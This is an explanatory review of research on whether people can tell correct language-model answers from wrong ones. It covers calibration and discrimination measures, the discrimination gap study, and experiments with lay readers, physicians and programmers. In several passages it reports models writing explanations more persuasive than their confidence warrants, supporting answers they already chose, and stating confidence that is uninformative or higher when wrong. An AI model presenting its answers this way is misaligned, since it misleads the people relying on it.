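# Can users tell correct language model answers from incorrect ones?

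## What does it mean to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to write new text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about symptoms, contracts, homework and broken code. Some of the answers are wrong, but they are written as fluently as the right ones and usually come without a figure for how likely they are to be true, so readers have to decide for themselves what to believe.

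Researchers who study that decision take most of their tools from psychology, which has spent decades measuring how people judge uncertain evidence. In the basic experiment, researchers collect a model's answers, establish which are correct, and ask people without that information to judge each one. The judgement may be a verdict (accept or reject) or a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls this probability *human confidence*, meaning a person's estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct, based only on what the model wrote.

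### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a user who reads all the answers says "70% sure" for each one. The user's *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, is perfect. But the user has no *discrimination*, which is how well a judge's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of its average level. The ratings don't help in choosing which answers to check, because the 30 wrong answers have the same rating as the 70 right ones.

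Conversely, a judge can discriminate perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a judge who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could sort the answers without error, but taking the 99% ratings at face value would mean believing many falsehoods.

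The second judge's ratings are much easier to fix. Relabelling 99% as 0% corrects them, but no relabelling can separate right answers from wrong ones when the first judge rates every answer 70%. Someone with time to check only five answers out of fifty needs discrimination to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the number itself, such as whether 90% is safe enough to act on.

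The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose a user gives 90% confidence to fifty answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% to another fifty, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.10, where zero is ideal. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that it also doesn't measure discrimination. A user who gives 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero if 70% of the answers are right, even though those ratings don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

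### Comparing answers in pairs

The most common measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The name comes from a graph, but the measure is easier to understand by comparing pairs of answers. Each possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer scores 1 if the correct answer got the higher confidence, 0 if it got the lower, and a half for a tie. The AUC is the average score across all pairs.

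Five answers are enough to do it by hand. A user gives 90%, 80% and 60% to three answers that happen to be correct, and 80% and 50% to two that happen to be wrong. That makes six pairs:

| | Wrong answer at 80% | Wrong answer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer at 80% | ½ | 1 |
| Correct answer at 60% | 0 | 1 |

The scores add up to 4.5, so the AUC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. If one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, there is a 75% chance that this user trusted the correct one more, with ties settled by a coin toss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the user tends to trust incorrect answers more than correct ones.

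The half point for ties affects the result. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only strict wins, so read literally, it would give an AUC of 0 to the user who rated every answer 70. That user should get 0.5, because identical ratings don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. The user in the table was somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 72% when the model was right 60% of the time. Subtracting 12 points from every rating would correct the average but leave the AUC at 0.75. In contrast, response biases can distort a plain correlation between confidence and correctness, as Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*.

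Servajean and Servajean argue that a judge's performance on the underlying task limits the information available for confidence, so two judges can differ in AUC simply because one is better at the task. They discuss models rating their own answers, but the argument also applies to people. A low AUC on questions about tax law may mean that the user read carelessly, or that nobody without legal training could have done better.

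### Accepting and rejecting

Outside the laboratory, most people accept or reject an answer without estimating the probability that it is correct. *Signal detection theory* deals with such yes-or-no judgements, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute its measures. The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of correctness, which varies in strength. Correct answers give stronger impressions on average, but some incorrect answers give stronger impressions than some correct ones. The reader sets a threshold, called the criterion, and accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than that.

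Accepting a correct answer is a *hit*. Accepting an incorrect one is a *false acceptance*, which the theory calls a false alarm. Rejecting a correct answer is a *false rejection*. A more lenient threshold leads to more false acceptances and fewer false rejections, and a stricter one does the opposite. Both errors can be reduced at once only if the impressions made by correct and incorrect answers overlap less.

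*D-prime*, written d′, measures the distance between the centres of the two sets, in standard deviations. Write H for the share of correct answers that the user accepts and F for the share of incorrect answers that the user accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.9 is about 1.28). A d′ of zero means that the user cannot tell the two kinds apart. *Response bias* is the general readiness to accept or reject, separate from that ability. The usual measure is the criterion,

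c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

which is negative for a user who leans towards accepting.

A user who accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones has z values of 1.28 and 0.84, so d′ is about 0.44, which is low. The criterion is about −1.06, a strong lean towards accepting answers. Stanislaw and Todorov also convert d′ to AUC by dividing it by the square root of 2 and finding the share of the bell curve below the result, which gives about 0.62 here.

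Now let the model be right 90% of the time and give this user 1,000 of its answers.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Incorrect answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user judges 830 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 83%. Accepting every answer unread would give 900 correct judgments. The user has some ability to tell right from wrong, but using it lowers the score because correct answers are so common. Rejecting just 10% of them produces 90 mistakes, while the user catches only 20 errors. Of the 890 answers the user accepts, 9% are wrong, only slightly below the 10% among all 1,000.

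If the model is right less than two thirds of the time, a user with these acceptance rates judges more answers correctly than someone who accepts every answer. This matters for interpreting experiments, since experimenters often choose hard questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked multiple-choice questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, got 55% of them right. With the same acceptance rates, the user in the example would judge 58.5% of those answers correctly, compared with 55% for someone who accepted everything.

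The percentage of correct judgements also depends on a user's bias, which the percentage alone does not reveal. A second user with the same d′ of 0.44 but no bias would accept about 59% of correct answers and 41% of incorrect ones. This user would catch 59 of the 100 errors instead of 20, but would make about 370 false rejections, and the share of correct judgements would fall to 59%. The two users are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and which of them behaves more sensibly depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with accepting everything, the first user avoids 20 false acceptances but makes 90 false rejections, which is worthwhile if believing a wrong answer does more than four and a half times the harm of doubting a right one. That could easily be true for a drug dose but probably isn't for a pub quiz.

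Confusing ability with bias leads to the wrong remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items later in a shift. The cause is usually a drift in response bias, and remedies for that drift would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see faults. Similarly, a warning that makes users doubt every answer a little more will reduce false acceptances even if they get no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

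The figure of 0.62 assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which a single pair of acceptance rates cannot test. Applying the pair-counting rule directly to the user's accept-or-reject verdicts, where most pairs are ties, gives an AUC of only 0.55. Graded confidence ratings avoid much of this guesswork. The equal-width assumption can fail, at least for models. In Cacioli's tests of three small open models, the probabilities they gave to their correct and incorrect answers had unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. On one set of trivia questions, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads put Mistral-7B ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39), while AUC put it behind (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli takes the d′ result as proof that Mistral discriminates better, but also reports that Mistral's d′ shifts considerably with how the confidence scores are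 grouped, so AUC is the safer guide there.

Labels also vary between studies. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the error as the thing to detect, so a "hit" is catching a mistake and response bias is the tendency to report one. Under their labels, the user in the example reports 20% of errors and wrongly reports 10% of correct answers. d′ is still 0.44, but the criterion changes sign.

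### Following the advice

Many experiments instead record whether people go along with the model, which researchers in human-computer interaction call *reliance*. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for separating reliance from how well users spot errors. They define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, since when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI.

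Suppose a user and a model disagree on ten questions, and the model is right on six of them and the user on the other four. A user who sides with the model on exactly the right six ends up with ten correct answers. A user who sides with it on six picked at random can expect about five. Both rely on the model 60% of the time, but the second user would have done better by always siding with the model, which gives six correct answers.

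Guo and colleagues use this to separate two causes of poor results. They first calculate the best score that an ideally rational person could reach with the same information, then the best score such a person could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The difference between those two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Separating the two losses helps resolve a familiar contradiction. In several experiments where people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, most of the lost score came from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations. The conventional definition counts this as too much reliance, even though the overall scores suggest too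 little.

People can also get better at detecting errors without getting more answers right. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, participants became better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own final answers did not improve. They could tell that an answer was probably wrong but did not have a better one.

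### What to compare users with

An AUC of 0.62 may be low because the text of an answer doesn't contain enough information to do better. Users' judgments can be compared with the model's own probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each candidate for the next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. The figure for the chosen letter serves as *model confidence*, a probability of being correct that users normally never see. In an illustration from Steyvers and colleagues, the correct answer is A, but the model picks C with a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation is 95% sure that C is right.

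These probabilities may not match how often the answers are correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities. Worse calibration, however, need not mean worse discrimination. A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that such statements have generally separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the underlying probabilities. Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5 and two other 2025 models to rate their confidence on simple two-choice tasks. The ratings carried information about which answers were correct, but in every case less than an ideal judge could have extracted.

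The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well model confidence and human confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the AUC for model confidence was 0.14 to 0.19 higher than for human confidence. The *calibration gap* is the difference in calibration error between model confidence and human confidence.

Any such figure also depends on where the wrong answers came from. Steyvers and colleagues used *natural errors*, which the model made on its own. Other experimenters use *planted errors*, which they insert deliberately. Planting errors lets them control how many there are, how serious they are and where they appear, and saves them from searching for errors in a model that seldom makes any. But a planted error may clash with the sentences around it, which were written to support something else. A natural error often comes with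 an explanation that the model wrote to support it, so a user who catches nine in ten planted errors might catch far fewer natural ones.

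## How do users compare with the model's own confidence?

Users are considerably worse than the model's own confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues named this difference the discrimination gap in a January 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found that the models' internal probabilities were higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 75% of the time. People who read the models' explanations ranked the correct answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

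### How the study worked

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions that run from high-school to professional level. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that the paper's charts label "GPT-4o", on trivia questions, which it answered in a few words. They picked 350 questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, 35 from each of ten subjects, and 336 for GPT-4o-mini from a pool of 5,000. They spread the questions roughly evenly over the range of model confidence, which made the sets harder than the collections they came from. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM2 50%, and GPT-4o-mini 63%.

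To measure GPT-4o-mini's confidence on trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". They used this method because trivia questions have no answer letters whose probabilities could serve as the measure.

The explanations came from a separate request. For the multiple-choice questions, the prompt stated the model's answer and asked for an explanation. One question describes a moving cart that hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and asks what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity and supported this with a paragraph on inelastic collisions and the conservation of momentum. The paragraph doesn't indicate how much probability the model assigned to that answer.

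The participants were native English speakers in the United States, with a median age of 34, recruited through the site Prolific. Each judged 40 questions, balanced across levels of model confidence, for a flat $8, or $5 in the shorter trivia sessions. For each question, they read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, they then picked an answer themselves, using the model's response and their own knowledge. The trivia groups skipped this step because it might have tempted them to search for the answer, and they were told not to look anything up.

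### Ratings of ordinary explanations

Experiment 1 used the explanations that the models wrote by default. It had 41 participants for GPT-3.5, 39 for PaLM2 and 42 for GPT-4o-mini.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC of human confidence | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| Calibration error of model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
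| Calibration error of human confidence | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of the participants' calibration error came from overestimating the models. Participants gave many high ratings to answers that were right much less often than the ratings implied. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were also overconfident, but less so. GPT-4o-mini was somewhat underconfident about its trivia answers.

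A small calibration gap did not mean a small discrimination gap. The paper describes the models' calibration error as much lower than people's throughout. That fits the multiple-choice questions but hardly fits the trivia questions, where the difference was 0.024. Yet the trivia questions produced the largest discrimination gap of the three. Participants' ratings there were about as well calibrated as the model's probabilities, but gave little help in picking out the wrong answers.

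Steyvers and colleagues computed the AUC for each participant and then averaged, so the figure of 0.59 describes a single reader. Pooling several people's ratings of the same answer would cancel some of their individual noise and would probably give a higher AUC. But few chatbot users have other people to rate the answers with them, so the single-reader figure is the right one for most purposes.

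### Changing the wording and the length

Experiment 2 tested what makes readers more or less confident. It had 60 new participants for GPT-3.5, 60 for PaLM2 and 59 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, regardless of the model's probabilities, so a participant might read "I am sure" above an answer to which the model had given a probability of 0.3.

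Participants' confidence closely followed the model's wording. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. For each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", the Bayes factor exceeded 100 with all three models. Long explanations also produced higher confidence than short ones (Bayes factor 25), and short ones produced higher confidence than the bare statement (Bayes factor over 100).

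Long explanations did not help users find the errors. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. Longer responses may not always be worse, since *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people rejected wrong answers most often when the responses were of medium length.

The 0.57 is surprisingly high, because those participants saw only a question, an answer and a statement of certainty that the experimenters had assigned without regard to the truth. Participants in Experiment 1, who had full explanations, scored only slightly higher, at about 0.59 to 0.60. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that readers' limited ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones came mostly from the question and the answer,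 and that the explanations raised their confidence but hardly improved that ability.

The instructions changed the arguments as well as the tone. When GPT-3.5 was told to give a short, unsure explanation for the cart question, it wrote a muddled sentence about momentum and ended by naming a different option as correct. Some participants may have lost confidence because the reasoning was bad. Experiment 3, with 81 participants, avoided much of this problem by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their default explanations as if they were unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The pattern of results was the same.

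### Matching the words to the probabilities

If readers take "I am not sure" seriously, a model that wrote it only when it gave its answer a low probability should help them. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a model by filtering the responses from Experiment 2, but did not build one and test it on people.

For GPT-3.5, their rule chose "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" when it was higher. The researchers kept a participant's rating only if the participant had seen the version the rule would have chosen. Because the versions were balanced, this discarded about two thirds of the ratings.

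Among the remaining ratings, human AUC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o-mini. The discrimination gap was smaller than with default explanations, by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM2 and half for GPT-4o-mini. Human calibration error fell to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's own calibration error was 0.141, so on trivia users were better calibrated than the model.

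These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best mix of AUC and calibration error on the same responses they were scoring. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, human AUC was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gain in AUC is about 0.045 smaller. On the other hand, the simulation may understate the benefit of honest wording, because its participants also read explanations in which "I am sure" meant nothing. People who used a system with honest wording for a month might come to rely on that wording more.

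The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers, and their scores help explain why. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of the questions right and the model got 52%. With PaLM2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They still did better than guessing, since the model was wrong on 61% of those questions and a random pick among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time.

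Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain why there was so little to gain. They model a person who chooses, question by question, between their own answer and an AI's. Overriding the AI helps only when the AI is less likely than the person to be right on that question. At the extreme, someone who knows nothing should always defer, so how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones makes no difference.

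To apply their formula to figures like those in the earlier study, suppose a model is right 55% of the time and a user working alone would be right 35% of the time, which is what online workers without special training score on similar questions. If the user can tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 and makes perfect use of that ability, the final score is 55.0%. An AUC of 0.69 raises it to 56.0%, and GPT-3.5's own 0.75 would raise it to only about 57.3%. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of one percentage point, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence against the matched wording. Users who can look things up or ask someone would benefit much more from knowing which answers to doubt.

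### Is the comparison fair?

The experiment's questions were spread evenly over model confidence, which could have raised the models' AUC by giving their probabilities a wide range. On the full collections, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.78 and PaLM2's was 0.73 for all the MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.85 for the 5,000 trivia questions. Two of these figures are higher than in the experiment and the third is only slightly lower, so the sampling did not inflate the models' AUC. (Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, which matches the full collection.) However, nobody had people rate the full collections, so the size of the gap between users and models on an ordinary mix of questions remains unknown.

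The sampling casts more doubt on the finding that people overestimate the models. GPT-3.5 got 63% right on the full MMLU set and 55% on the selected questions. GPT-4o-mini got 85% right on the full trivia sample but only 63% on the selected questions. People who based their expectations on ordinary use would therefore have looked overconfident partly because the researchers selected a larger share of questions that were hard for the model. A general tendency to trust the model too much does not affect the AUC.

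Participants also lacked expertise. At the end of the session, they estimated how well they would do alone on each of the ten MMLU subjects, and the median estimates ran from 30% to 45%. The researchers compared participants who estimated above 50% on a subject with those who estimated below. With GPT-3.5, the more confident group had an AUC of 0.600 and the less confident group 0.579, with no good evidence of a real difference, and calibration error was almost identical. This is a weak test of expertise because it relies on self-assessment, and someone who expects to score 55% in high-school physics is not an expert. The study therefore measured the gap between users and the model's own confidence only for lay readers.

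A model's confidence is only a moderate guide to whether its answers are correct, so it is a modest standard for users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, in line with the average in the literature. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. (That paper uses "discriminative gap" differently, to mean the distance between a model's own separation and perfect separation.) For some tasks, confidence is even less informative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows datasets on which an AI's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. On such a task, a small discrimination gap would mean only that neither the model's confidence nor the user's was much help in telling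 right answers from wrong ones.

Finally, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are old models, from 2022 and 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, but their confidence may not have become more reliable at the same rate. Li and Steyvers compared language models on several benchmarks and found that they differed widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and that these differences did not closely follow accuracy.

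### Why the text does not carry the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses but test neither. One concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers show people alternative responses, record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of what they like. People like detailed and generally longer explanations, so this training could yield text that is more convincing than the model's probabilities warrant. Steyvers and Peters, drawing on work by Zhou and colleagues, add that people also disfavor responses that express uncertainty, so the training could remove hedges that users need.

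The other hypothesis is that language models tend to support the answer they have already written, because they produce each piece of text to fit what comes before it. The most likely continuation is one that supports the answer, even if that answer was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. The authors compare this to *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to think better of an option after they have chosen it.

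*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provides some support for this second account, although it measures ratings of answers and doesn't look at explanations. Models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. The difference was largest for a group of incorrect answers, where confidence rose from near zero when they were presented as the user's to as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. This finding also bears on the design of the 2025 study, because its multiple-choice prompt presented the answer as the model's own, with the words "the answer you give is" followed by the letter. A prompt that asked for the considerations on both sides might have produced text that was more informative to readers.

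Experiment 2 limits how much either hypothesis can explain. All three models could still write "I am not sure" when prompted to, even after choosing an answer and after all their training. The default prompt did not connect this hedging to the models' probabilities.

### Follow-ups with newer models

Few studies compare users' judgements with the model's own confidence. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure one or the other, but none measures both lay readers' ratings and a current model's internal confidence on the same answers. The difference in how well the two separate correct answers from incorrect ones is therefore unmeasured for the models people use today.

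The closest follow-up with human participants is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It had 125 high-school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 is a 2025 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The participants had learned enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a base payment plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

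Participants who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of cases correctly. Those who also read a standard explanation, written afterwards to argue for the answer, judged 58.3% correctly. They accepted more of the right answers (74% against 60%) but also slightly more of the wrong ones (58% against 54%). The bell-curve formula converts these rates to AUCs of about 0.54 for the bare answer and 0.62 for the explanation, close to the human figures for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. With 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be random. Participants in this study had money at stake and still did little better than chance, which weakens one possible objection to the earlier result, that participants on a flat fee had no reason to try.

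Recent figures for models' stated confidence are discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging the age of a text's author. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right (−0.015 over 309 responses). The same was true of DeepSeek V4, whose confidence stayed close to 88% throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 gave higher confidence when they were wrong. This is only one unusual task, but stated confidence is the only kind most users see.

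Training can improve a model's statements of confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini to give a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. Before training, the numbers clustered around 0.85 to 0.95. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.52 on a harder version of MMLU, 0.53 on school mathematics problems and 0.75 on trivia. On the first two sets, a user would have learned almost nothing from them about which answers were correct. The test sets were unusually hard because the team had removed many questions on which the model gave the same answer every time.

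The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and counted how often its most common answer came up. They checked how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that percentage. AUC rose to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83, while the model's accuracy stayed the same. The gains were only 0.04 to 0.06 on medical, legal and common-misconception questions, which were not part of the training. This method puts a usable figure into a single response, whereas the 2025 study had to prompt its models twice, once for the probability and again for a suitably worded explanation. The researchers did not test the method with human readers, so its effect on users is unknown.

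Another experiment from the same group suggests that people could learn to use such a figure. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 participants 50 rounds each with a simulated AI that named the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue to whether the computer would mark its answer right or wrong. Participants got feedback on their judgement after each round. When the AI's confidence was neither too high nor too low on average, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten (d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2). They did equally well with a consistently overconfident AI because they learned to discount its numbers. These conditions were favourable, since an ideal judge could have reached 97% and real users seldom get immediate feedback. In *Too Sure for Our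 Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that displaying low or miscalibrated confidence led people to reject even accurate advice.

Participants had much more trouble when Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned to use the reversed signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 showed the same reversal on the author-age task, but it was far weaker, so a user would find it even harder to notice.

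## How often do people catch errors in health answers, code, lessons and professional drafts?

In tasks closer to everyday use, people have missed between about 40% and nearly 90% of the errors they were shown. The range is wide partly because researchers measured different things. Some asked people to judge each answer, as in the laboratory studies. Others had people correct a draft, review code or press a button to report a problem, so errors that people noticed but did not act on counted as missed.

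### Health answers read by lay people

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people can tell good medical answers from poor ones. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where registered physicians reply. Four physicians marked each of the model's answers as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. An answer counted as "high accuracy" if none of them marked it inaccurate and at most two marked it maybe accurate. The other 44% counted as "low accuracy".

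In one experiment, 96 online participants each read ten answers, some by physicians and some by the model, without knowing who had written which. They accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid (the false acceptance rate) and rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones (the false rejection rate). By the bell-curve formula, these rates give an AUC of about 0.64, only slightly above the figures for lay readers of exam and trivia answers. The participants could tell the answers apart a little, but they leaned very strongly towards accepting them. If they had judged all 150 answers at these rates, 42% of the answers they accepted would have been low accuracy, compared with 44% of the whole set.

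They judged a smaller share of the physicians' answers valid, 81%, and found those answers harder to understand. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The physician said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know the condition has no obvious reason to object to that answer.

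The 87% probably overstates how often people accepted bad advice. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called maybe accurate still went into the low-accuracy group. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. They rated the model's answers less accurate than the HealthTap physicians' answers, whereas six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference.

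### Drafts and diagnoses read by doctors

Doctors have medical knowledge that patients lack, but they don't always apply it when they review a draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

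The 20 physicians let through, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, so one very hard case does not explain the average. Only one physician fixed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Time pressure may explain some of this. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers compared AI-written replies with real ones in 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. A doctor who checked every draft that thoroughly would lose the time the drafts were supposed to save.

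A wrong diagnosis from a model can also change what a doctor concludes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

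Physicians offered only error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered some flawed ones. If these averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three altered cases was probably about twice this 14.4-point difference, because both groups were offered sound advice on the other three. The trial can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate, because a physician can reach a wrong diagnosis without ChatGPT's help, and one who never opened a suggestion neither accepted nor rejected it.

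Doctors may also sense that a response is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases in stages, seeing more of a model's output each time. The models' errors arose naturally, as the researchers gave them real admission records and used default settings. Physicians tended to rate biased responses as neutral or bad, but after seeing them, their own answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are very imprecise (one odds ratio of 46 has a confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900), so only their direction is informative. An unchanged answer could also come from a physician who already had the right diagnosis and ignored bad advice.

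Professional review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a reviewer may be able to check it against a recording or their memory of the visit. Someone reading a drafted reply to a patient, however, has to know the facts already or look them up.

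### Programmers and paid code reviewers

Programmers can often test an answer by running it, which should make errors easier to find. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) reports incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Twelve programmers rated a sample of these answers side by side with answers written by people.

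The programmers failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers. All twelve had tried out code from at least one answer in their own software, and seven had searched the web and read documentation. They often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or working through long documentation. Seven blamed ChatGPT's logical and readable explanations for their misses, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with twelve people they could have detected only a large one.

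On average, the programmers rated ChatGPT's answers lower for correctness than the human answers, at 3.21 against 4.41. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. An answer counted as incorrect if it had even one wrong statement or misused technical term, so some of the incorrect answers they failed to spot may have had working code.

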